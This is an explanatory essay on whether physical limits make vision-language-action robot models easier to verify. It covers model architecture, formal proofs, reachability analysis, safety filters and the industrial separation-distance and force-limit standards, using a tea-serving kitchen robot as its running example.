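# Does physical grounding make robot foundation models easier or harder to verify?

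## Robot foundation models and what it means to verify them

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers pretrain on broad data, such as images and text from the web, and then adapt to control robots across many tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which maps camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to robot movements. For decades, laboratories built a separate controller for each job, such as stitching a wound or climbing stairs, and research on robot safety developed around these machines. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that engineers can define safety clearly for such narrow systems, as in the rule that a factory arm must not hit anyone who enters its workspace. Safety is harder to define for a robot that accepts any instruction in any home.

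Verifying a system means proving that it meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long done this for some software and for some robot controllers that involve no learning. For VLA models, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) still lists guarantees over whole robot trajectories as an open problem. One view holds that such guarantees should be easier to prove for robots than for chatbots, because a robot obeys known physics and its motors have physical limits. Whether this is right depends on how the models work and what a proof covers.

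The running example is a mobile robot arm (a wheeled base with an arm and a gripper) in a family kitchen. Someone tells it to bring Maria a cup of hot tea.

### From camera image to motor

Suppose the arm runs on π0.7, a VLA model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Its construction is fairly typical, and the paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes it in enough detail to trace a movement from camera to motor.

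Two or three times a second, the robot's computer collects images from up to four cameras, the current positions of the arm's joints and the text of the instruction. A vision encoder converts each image, scaled to 448 by 448 pixels, into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The tokens pass through the backbone, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), counting those in the encoder. The backbone's pretraining on pictures and text lets it connect the word "cup" in the instruction with the cup on the counter.

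The action head, a smaller network of 860 million parameters, takes the backbone's internal values and produces an action chunk. In π0.7, a chunk is a sequence of 50 commands covering one second of movement. The head builds the chunk using flow matching. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use this technique in *ScaleVLA* and give its equations. In training, they mix a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε to get (1 − s)ε + sA, where s lies between 0 and 1, and teach the head to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, the head starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions for a few steps (five in π0.7) to produce an action chunk.

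Because the noise is fresh each time, identical images and instructions can produce different movements. Li and colleagues therefore write the policy, which maps a robot's observations to its actions, as a probability distribution over actions, given the observations so far and the instruction. A proof about such a policy has to cover every possible draw of the noise, unless the noise is fixed in advance.

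The last stage is a much simpler proportional-derivative controller, which sets the effort of each motor to roughly P × (commanded angle − actual angle) − D × (joint speed), where P and D are constants that an engineer tunes. The controller carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 commands before a newer chunk replaces the rest. The work is divided this way because big backbones are slow. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) explains that a robot would get its feedback late and move unstably if it had to wait for a language model's full reasoning before every small movement.

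Most VLA models learn by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the movements they made. The training objective has no term for spills or collisions. Physical Intelligence includes failed attempts in the training data of π0.7, labeled for quality and mistakes, and at run time sets the labels to the highest quality and "Mistake: false". This improves performance but doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid mistakes.

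### Sizes and speeds

Histories of robot foundation models usually start with Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023. RT-2 is a vision-language model with added output tokens that stand for robot actions, so it generates movements the way it generates words. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, followed in 2024. Its training data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Generating an action token by token takes longer the more numbers the action contains, so many later systems use separate action heads.

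Current models vary widely in size. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters in total and sends 50 commands per second to most of its robots and 20 to a heavier industrial arm. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released for humanoid robots, has a 2-billion-parameter backbone. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues attached an action head to a backbone of 552 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are active for each token. Running on four data-centre processors, the system took a median of 216 milliseconds per action chunk in simulation and 384 milliseconds on a real robot.

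Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, divides control among three neural networks that run at different speeds. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the slowest network interprets language and the scene, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third, with 10 million parameters, drives the motors 1,000 times a second. This third network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. An engineer verifying this robot therefore has to analyse a neural network, though a small one, even at the lowest level of control, where π0.7 uses a one-line formula.

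What counts as a robot foundation model is also changing. In November 2026 NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, one of a new group of models that *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) calls "world action models", which predict future camera images together with the robot's actions. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, according to the journalist 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. General-purpose models can now control robots as well, but the same article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds per inference, which is far too slow to steer an arm around someone walking past.

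### The closed loop

A robot's action partly determines its own next input, whereas a chatbot's next input usually comes from the user. If a robot's gripper nudges a cup and tilts it, the next image shows a tilted cup. This cycle of action and input is called a closed loop. Li and colleagues note that a single perception error can cascade through the loop over a long sequence of actions. A tilted cup may be rare in the training data, so the robot's next movement may be worse than its last.

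*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that robots typically execute each chunk of commands open-loop, meaning that new images don't influence it. The controller still corrects the joints, but it has no information about people. For example, if π0.7 takes 240 milliseconds to compute a chunk (the longest delay in its training) and the robot executes 25 commands from each chunk, the last of those commands is based on an image about three quarters of a second old. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers roughly a metre in that time.

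One might try to prove a property of the network alone, such as that a slight change in kitchen lighting never shifts a commanded joint angle by more than one degree. One might also try to prove a property of the closed loop, in which the network, the robot and its surroundings affect each other, such as that the arm never hits a person. People care about the closed-loop property, and a proof about the network alone does not establish it, because one-degree errors can add up over hundreds of commands.

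### What a proof covers

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the inputs under consideration and of the outcomes that the system must avoid or bring about. It also needs a model of the world. For a closed loop the model usually amounts to two functions:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t)), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is the action and w collects the disturbances, such as a slippery floor;
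- o(t) = h(x(t), w(t)), where o is what the cameras and joint sensors deliver.

The policy computes the action a(t) from the observations and the instruction. Verifying a safety requirement means proving that the state never enters a forbidden set U during the stated period, for any starting state in a set X, any instruction in a set L, any disturbance in a set W and any draw of the policy's noise.

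Proving a property for every input is hard because there are so many possible inputs. A single colour image of 448 by 448 pixels consists of 602,112 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes about 10^1,450,000 possible images. Nearly all are meaningless static, but the rest are still far too many to test one by one, so a proof has to handle whole sets of inputs at once.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes model checking, the classical form of verification. An algorithm explores all possible executions of a simplified, step-by-step model of the system. It either confirms that every one satisfies the specification or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it.

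A verification method is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that satisfies it. Suppose a robot's gripper may not exceed 0.25 metres per second near a person, and its true top speed there, over all inputs in the set, is 0.22. A sound method that rounds upwards at each step of its calculation might produce a bound of 0.31. It must then return "unknown" although the robot is within the limit, so it is incomplete. This creates extra work but doesn't lead the method to approve an unsafe robot, whereas an unsound method could approve one that reaches 0.40. Engineers often give up completeness to get an answer in a reasonable time, but they need soundness for an approval to count as proof.

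In testing, by contrast, engineers run the system on a sample of inputs and count what happens. The result depends on the sample, sometimes drastically. Yu and colleagues' large model completed 96.1% of its tasks on average in LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. When they changed the objects or surroundings but not the model, the average fell to 45.1%. Both figures are correct for the situations tested, but engineers could not have inferred the second from the first. Falsification is a kind of testing in which an algorithm searches for an input that makes the system violate the requirement. One such input proves that the system can violate it, but a search that finds none leaves the question open.

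Run-time checking differs from both because it deals only with the robot's current situation. A safety filter, for example, examines each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a requirement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a check of this general type in Google DeepMind's current robots. A reasoning model, separate from the VLA model, can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. The reasoning model is also a neural network, and a good score on a human-proximity benchmark is only a test result for the check. To prove that the robot always stops in time, someone would have to verify the check together with the brakes, delays and sensors.

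Even a flawless proof shows only that a robot meets its specification in a model of the world. Suppose engineers prove the tea robot safe on the assumption that each chunk arrives within 240 milliseconds of the image it is based on. The 552-billion-parameter system had a median delay of 384 milliseconds on a real robot, so the assumption would fail more than half the time and the proof would not apply. The specification can also be incomplete. If it contains only speed limits, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies it. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish safety requirements, which hold "always", from guarantees, which come true "eventually". The tea robot's specification needs both, including a guarantee that Maria gets her tea.

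### Physical and contextual requirements

The tea errand needs at least two safety requirements of different kinds. One is that the gripper moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within half a metre of the arm (the figures are illustrative). This is a physical requirement, meaning it uses measurable quantities such as distance, speed or force. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on changing quantities, expresses it in one line: throughout the errand, distance ≥ 0.5 or speed ≤ 0.25. The formula also yields a margin that shows how close a run came to violating the requirement.

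The other requirement is that the robot must not hand hot tea to anyone who cannot safely hold it, such as a small child. This requirement is contextual, meaning that it depends on what things are, what they are for or what people intend. An arm that passes the cup to Maria's three-year-old at 0.1 metres per second is well within the physical requirement but still breaks the contextual one. No sensor measures whether a person can safely hold the tea, and expressing that condition as a set of forbidden states is itself a hard problem.

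Developers already divide the work in much the same way. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for a VLA model that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends a separate reasoning model for what it calls semantic safety, and low-level controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and limiting force. It also recommends safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware.

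## The argument that physics limits what must be verified

A proof that follows π0.7 from camera to motor has to cover an astronomical number of images. The argument from physics starts at the other end. Whatever the model computes, it changes the kitchen only by moving a particular robot, and engineers know a great deal about how that robot can move. The argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

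1. A robot's motion follows known equations over a few state variables.
2. Motors and mechanics bound what any policy can make the robot do in a given time.
3. Trusted sensors can measure the quantities that decide whether a situation is safe.
4. Engineers can define harm in those quantities.
5. So engineers can prove the robot safe for every output that its model might give.

The equations in premise 1 come from classical mechanics. For an arm with rigid links they are

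M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ

where q lists the joint angles, q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations, M describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration, C accounts for the forces that moving links exert on each other, g is the pull of gravity and τ lists the motor torques. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and a wheeled base adds six more numbers for its position, heading and motion. About twenty numbers therefore describe the tea robot's own movement, against 602,112 in one camera image. Premise 2 adds that each torque in τ has a maximum.

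If these premises hold, safety can be proved without analysing the policy π. A proof through the network must show that the next state f(x, π(o), w) stays outside the forbidden set U for every observation o. But whatever π outputs, the motors can only carry out commands in the set A of physically possible commands, so it is enough to show that f(x, a, w) stays outside U for every a in A. This proof holds regardless of the model's size, training or random noise. Suppose the gripper cannot exceed 1 metre per second and Maria is standing still half a metre away. In 0.3 seconds the gripper travels at most 30 centimetres, so no output can make it hit her in that time, even if the camera image is pure static.

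After half a second, though, the gripper could reach her. To extend the guarantee, engineers can make the robot so slow or weak that its worst output is harmless, or they can add a trusted component that checks each command and replaces the dangerous ones. Advocates of the argument favour different options.

### Checked commands and weak motors

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Provably safe systems*. They want engineers to design machines from the start so that they can be proved safe. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the machine carries it out. These contracts would control drones and robots, among other machines, and one example is a plane that won't fly into buildings. An untrusted AI could propose the action and supply the proof. People would have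 to trust only the specification and the program that checks proofs, which can be as short as 300 lines. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", rather than persuading a judge that a system is safe.

This plan does not involve verifying a network like π0.7. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for formal proof. They would rather have AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They also compare their hardware to a law of nature, saying it could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. But this is an analogy. A chip that refuses a command is a designed part that somebody may have designed or built badly, whereas a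 motor too weak to throw a kettle can't throw one even without such a chip.

The argument's premises include known equations, trusted sensors and a definition of harm, which its proponents treat largely as research goals. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error that engineers make when they treat a physical system as a computation, and building sensors that are provably valid, since an attacker might alter the video from a single camera. As for specifying "Don't harm humans", they reply that provable safety can achieve a lot first with requirements that are easier to state, such as those in cybersecurity.

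*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes hardware bounds on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever state its software is in. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software was trying to do, and these bounds likewise cannot be "convinced" or "tricked". This is attractive for a robot that takes instructions in words, because no instruction can raise a motor's maximum torque.

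Young relies on premise 2 but rejects premise 4 as a general claim, arguing on information-theoretic grounds that no specification fully captures harm. Under Young's proposal, which is conceptual work in progress, hardware would determine what a robot "can't" do, but software would still have to determine what it "should" do. Young hopes that someone will work with robotics laboratories to map which safety parameters of existing robots are physically verifiable and which depend on software. Young also asks whether a limit on force could make the rest of the verification problem tractable, as premise 5 assumes.

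A more modest version of the argument requires only safety layers that work when the AI is wrong. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez calls for a physical emergency brake and for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A mechanical stop can keep an arm out of a fixed region, but a zone around a person moves with them, so the robot has to locate that person. If it does this with a neural network, the safety guarantee still depends on a neural network.

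### Complete laws and usable models

The fullest debate about these ideas took place on the forum LessWrong in August 2024. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no proof about the landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

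Omohundro replied in the comments that physics does have complete laws for everyday purposes. Citing the physicist Sean Carroll, he wrote that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. They hold at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Engineering handbooks add equations for gears, bearings and springs, based on both fundamental physics and experiments.

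He also pointed out that a proof need not simulate every moment. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys m(dv/dt) = −kx, where x is its displacement from the rest position and v is its velocity. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², changes at the rate v(m(dv/dt) + kx), which is zero. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from its rest position. A commenter doubted that anything this simple exists for complex systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but answered that people can constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints. For a robot arm, this means proving things about the arm without having to predict what the network will do. Motors add energy to the arm, but only as fast as their maximum power allows.

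The critics' better objection concerns the steps between fundamental laws and engineering models. One commenter argued that the approximations used in these steps are specific to each application and depend on measurements, and that engineers overbuild to damp the effects they cannot model. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure. Another participant disagreed about the physics, saying that an ideal computer could calculate water's freezing point from the Standard Model, but probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

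The arm equation above leaves out friction in the gears, bending in the links and tea sloshing in the cup. A proof can tolerate these omissions if the set W of disturbances is large enough to contain the resulting errors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) includes this idea in its definition of a guarantee, which holds relative to a world model that should cover all relevant future effects of the system and, where feasible, over-approximate them. But with a larger W, the proof must allow for more places the robot might end up, so it is more likely to fail even when the robot is safe.

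Engineers can build reliable bridges with imperfect models. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro suggested writing the design rules for bridges in a formal language, so that anyone could check a proof that a new bridge follows them. A commenter objected that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro conceded that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was a reason to want proofs.

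This objection matters for robots even when nobody is malicious. "Every output that the model might give" includes commands that no sensible operator would send, such as rapid reversals that make the arm vibrate, and engineers may have checked the equations only against ordinary movements. Premise 5 therefore requires a more accurate version of premise 1 than would be needed for a factory arm with a fixed routine.

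Someone also has to choose how detailed the model should be. A commenter in the thread discussed the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, observing that it is impossible to prove from fundamental physics that the ship would keep its power, but trivial to prove it from a circuit diagram in which power sources never fail. Similarly, a proof that assumes a robot's brakes always work is easy to write but doesn't cover worn brakes. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, and concludes that guarantees about physical machines would need intensive, continuous inspection.

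The most relevant counterexample in the thread is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the US aviation regulator has since deployed the system. The verification is a real proof about moving machines, but it has the limits that Dickson describes. As a reply noted, it covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

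Faster theorem proving will not settle the dispute. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he believed this would make safety applications possible. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he thought the main difficulty came earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. For example, someone still has to measure the friction coefficient that an AI prover uses.

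### Intended behaviour and harmlessness

Even with a perfect model of the robot, a proof might cover too little of the world. A commenter on Dickson's post distinguished proving that a program behaves as intended from proving that it harms nothing else. The commenter thought existing techniques could handle much of the first task, such as proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. The second task requires ruling out cases like a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The proof would have to include the ways in which actions can damage the rest of the world, and nobody has a list of them.

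The tea robot faces both tasks. Keeping its gripper below 0.25 metres per second concerns only the robot, but whether anyone gets hurt because it put the tea on the edge of the table also depends on the tablecloth, the toddler and what happens a minute later. Motor limits don't help much with the second task, since they bound the energy that the robot supplies but not the energy that it releases. For example, a robot needs very little force to turn the knob of a gas hob and release the gas.

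Omohundro replied that critics had read too much into the proposal. He and Tegmark did not claim that formal methods could guarantee every desired safety property, and he said such methods might help "someday" with problems such as navigating a city in an autonomous vehicle. This makes their position easier to defend but weakens it as support for premise 4, because a family kitchen is at least as messy an environment as a city street. Researchers on embodied AI also tend to treat physical checks as one part of safety. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey, recommends checking a robot's proposed plans and actions against physical constraints, alongside separate semantic and contextual requirements.

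### Software can be copied exactly

Physical grounding arguably also makes verification harder. Developers can copy a software environment bit for bit, run an AI agent in the copy, replay a failure with identical inputs and restore the original state. In the database example, the commenter noted that even the external environment can be "known to the last bit" and that developers could reproduce the bug exactly. For software of this kind, the function f in the proof can be the program itself, whereas for a robot it is always an approximation.

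The robot must also estimate its current state x. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that joint encoders track an arm's movement, while force and touch sensors can reveal resistance or slipping. A mobile robot must also work out where its base is, how well the floor supports it and what state the object is in. Obstructed views can hide errors in a tool's position. The twenty or so numbers that describe the robot are fairly easy to measure, unlike those that describe Maria and the cup.

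Undoing a mistake is harder too. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, warn that embodiment may make rollback, sandboxing and shut-off much harder. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't reverse a spill of hot tea. Switching a robot off can also be unsafe, for example when it is holding a full cup over someone's lap. Because physical trials are slow and expensive, developers cannot make up for a poor model by running more trials.

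This reverse argument is strong for an agent in a sealed sandbox but weaker for most of the software that people use. A chatbot's environment includes its user, whom no developer can copy or reset, and an agent on the internet deals with servers whose code its developers have never seen. Exact copies also help more with testing than with proof, since nobody can replay every possible input. Software also has the disadvantage that no motor limits the damage it can do. A program can send a million messages in the time a gripper takes to move 30 centimetres.

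### What would test the premises

The premises must all hold for the same robot at the same time. A fixed arm behind a fence might satisfy the first three, but that would show little about whether a mobile robot in a kitchen does. The following evidence would help test each premise.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known equations, few variables | Real robots stay within a small, stated error of the model, even while touching and carrying things | Contact, liquids or people make the error too large for a useful proof |
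| 2. Limits on any policy | Calculated limits hold on real hardware for every command, including strange ones | Robots exceed the limits when parts wear out or loads shift, or the limits exist only in software that can fail |
| 3. Trusted sensors | Engineers can bound the error in the measured distance to a person, even when something blocks the view | Sensors miss people, or an attacker can fool them |
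| 4. Harm in measurable quantities | Limits on distance, speed and force rule out nearly all the ways in which a robot could injure someone | Robots cause serious harm while obeying every numerical limit |
| 5. Proof for every output | Engineers complete such a proof for a robot that still does useful work | Proofs succeed only for robots too slow or weak to be useful, or depend on the foundation model seeing correctly |

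## Limits that hold whatever the robot's model decides

Engineers can test premise 2 in its strongest form by calculating every position an arm could reach in the next second, whatever commands its model sends.

### Where any command could take the robot

The forward reachable set contains all states that a system can get to from given starting states in a given time. If the model might output anything, the set has to allow for every possible sequence of commands:

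R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) ∈ X, with a(s) ∈ A and w(s) ∈ W for all s up to t}

As before, X contains the starting states, A the commands the motors can physically carry out, and W the disturbances. If R(t) contains no forbidden state, no output of the model can put the robot in a forbidden state at time t. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes R(t) from the reachable tube, which contains the states reachable at any moment up to t. Safety proofs need the tube because checking only R(0.5) could miss a gripper that strikes Maria's hand after 0.3 seconds and has moved clear by 0.5 seconds.

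A very simple robot might be a carriage that starts at rest on a straight rail and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction. After t seconds it can be anywhere within t² metres of its starting point: 4 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, 25 centimetres after half a second and a metre after one second. For an arm with seven joints, the exact set of reachable states is curved and complicated, so engineers usually compute an over-approximation, such as a box that is guaranteed to contain it. If the box contains no forbidden states, neither does the set inside it.

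These sets grow quickly. Within several seconds, the tea robot's tube covers every spot in the kitchen that its gripper can reach, including where Maria is standing. A trusted component therefore has to check the robot's commands throughout an errand, and engineers need to know the last moment it can still step in.

### States from which a safe command still exists

Engineers find that moment by working backwards from the forbidden states. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the worst disturbances will force a violation within the time horizon, whatever commands the robot carries out. From any state outside the tube, a safe response exists. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. The forbidden states are those in which they are closer than that. The tube also includes states in which they are further apart, but the first aircraft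 cannot turn away in time if the second flies the worst possible course.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing this tube. It starts from a function l(x), the distance between the current state and the forbidden set U, which is negative inside U. In the notation of Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, slightly simplified, the value function is

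V(x, t) = max over commands, min over disturbances, min over s from t to T, of l(x(s))

where T is the end of the time horizon. In words, V is the closest that the system will come to the forbidden set if the best possible commands meet the worst possible disturbances. If V is positive, a safe response exists. If V is zero or negative, it is too late.

For the carriage, V is easy to work out. Suppose it is moving at speed v towards a person standing still at distance d. Its best command is full braking, which stops it in v²/4 metres, so V = d − v²/4. At 1 metre per second and half a metre away, V is 0.25 metres. At 1.5 metres per second and the same distance, V is about −0.06 metres, so a collision is certain even though the carriage hasn't touched anyone.

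For more complicated systems, V is the solution of a differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over a, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, a, w), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes. The first term means that V stays constant while both sides make their best moves, and the second means that V can never exceed the current distance. The carriage satisfies the equation. The first term is zero under full braking because the shrinking distance lowers V at the rate v and the falling speed raises it at the same rate.

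The solution also gives the safe command, which is the value of a that maximises the first term. An engineer can let the model issue any command while V is positive and switch to the safe command at the edge of the tube. The robot then stays safe under every disturbance in W. But Lin and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes the controller has access to the true state, while a robot with cameras has only an estimate.

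### The cost of the calculation

Computers normally solve the equation on a grid that covers all possible states. With 100 points per axis, the carriage needs 10,000 cells, since its state consists of a distance and a speed. A point moving in three dimensions has three position and three speed coordinates, so it needs 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. At four bytes per cell, storing the grid for a single moment takes four terabytes. A seven-joint arm, with fourteen coordinates, would need 10²⁸ cells.

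*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) puts the classical method's practical limit at about five dimensions. Faster computers have not raised that limit much, because each extra dimension multiplies the work by 100. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (November 2026) still describes the method as confined to low-dimensional systems.

Engineers can sometimes split a system into parts. If the point's three directions of motion are independent, three grids of 10,000 cells can replace the single grid of 10¹² cells. But the joints of an arm exert forces on each other as they move. Engineers can still split the arm into parts if they treat these forces as disturbances, though the set of states they can prove safe is then smaller.

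Another option is to train a neural network to approximate V, penalising it wherever its output fails to satisfy the equation. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, improve the choice of training states. They note that basic versions of the technique often produce inaccurate value functions, and that a leading rival method adds a final training phase to reduce false positives. A false positive, the most serious error here, is an unsafe state with a positive V. Engineers can test a learned tube on random states to derive a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof for every state.

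Knowing the equations therefore doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Nobody can compute the exact tube on a grid for a whole arm among moving people. Engineers make more progress on smaller problems, such as calculating how the distance between one point on the robot and one person changes while the robot brakes.

### Correcting commands as they arrive

A control barrier function gives engineers a way to act on the smaller question while the robot is running. It is a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly in the states that count as safe, and for every safe state the robot must have some command that satisfies

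∇h · f(x, a) + γh(x) ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, describe the usual way to turn this into a safety filter. At each step, a small optimisation problem finds the command closest to the proposed one that meets the condition.

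The carriage's value function, d − v²/4, can serve as h. Let γ be 2 per second, and suppose the carriage approaches Maria at 1 metre per second:

- At 75 centimetres, h is 0.5 and the filter allows any acceleration up to zero, so the carriage may keep its speed but not increase it.
- At 50 centimetres, h is 0.25 and the carriage must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder.
- At 25 centimetres, h is zero and only full braking will do.

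If the model commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared at 50 centimetres, the filter changes it to braking at the same rate. If the model already commands braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the filter changes nothing. The filter does the same calculation whether the command comes from a VLA model or any other source.

A filter can leave the robot stuck, though. Ajeyemi and colleagues explain that filtered systems can have new resting points, where the proposed command and the correction cancel out. An arm might halt in front of a chair because the model keeps steering it towards a cup behind the chair and the filter keeps blocking that motion. Some of these resting points are stable, so a small nudge won't free the robot.

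Unlike a maximum torque, a filter also needs a correct distance, a correct speed and a computer and brakes that work.

### How far away a person must be

Suppose the tea robot moves at 1 metre per second towards someone who is walking towards it. Its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, during which the robot travels 0.10 metres. It then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which takes another 0.5 seconds and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres. In total the robot moves 0.35 metres in 0.6 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time. To stop before they meet, the robot must start to react when they are at least 1.31 metres apart.

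Industrial engineers call this the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the standard formula:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are how far the person moves (0.96 metres here), how far the robot moves while it reacts (0.10) and its braking distance (0.25). C is how far someone can get into the sensor's field before it detects them, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The required distance is therefore always more than 1.31 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* adds that the reaction time has to be the worst case, not the average, and has to include slow software and hardware faults.

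The result depends heavily on the robot and its delays, as the same calculation shows for three variations:

| Case | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Robot travels | Person walks | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.35 m | 0.96 m | 1.31 m |
| Slower robot | 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.04 m | 0.36 m | 0.40 m |
| Gentler braking | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.76 m | 2.36 m |
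| Older image | 1 m/s | 0.75 s | 2 m/s² | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 3.00 m |

The slower robot would satisfy the tea errand's rule, which limits speed to 0.25 metres per second within half a metre of a person, with about 10 centimetres left for sensor error. The last case assumes an image as old as it can get while π0.7 carries out a chunk of commands. Three metres is more space than many kitchens have, so the safety system needs its own fast sensors.

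The calculation uses a conventional walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for people, which the robot's limits don't control. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.8 metres in the original example instead of 0.96. The motors limit only the robot's share of the distance. No limit on the robot can stop somebody from walking into it, but the robot is guaranteed to be standing still when they do.

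### What industrial standards require

Factories have used such limits for years. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and makes the formula for separation distance binding.

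The formula belongs to a method called speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows proportionally as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field.

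The standard's other main method, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps it weak. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. If a body region behaves like a spring of stiffness k and can tolerate a force F, it can absorb an energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact, ½μv², gives

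v_max = F/√(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

With illustrative values of 200 newtons for the force limit, 25,000 newtons per metre for stiffness, 10 kilograms for the moving part of the robot and 40 for a torso, the arm may move at up to about 0.45 metres per second. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, with separate values for a blow from which the body can recoil and for clamping, where it can't. Companies that install robots for contact with people must now measure the forces and pressures, not just calculate them. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body, mentions a new test for the maximum force of each Class I manipulator. Such measurements are good evidence for premise 2 because they check the limit on real hardware.

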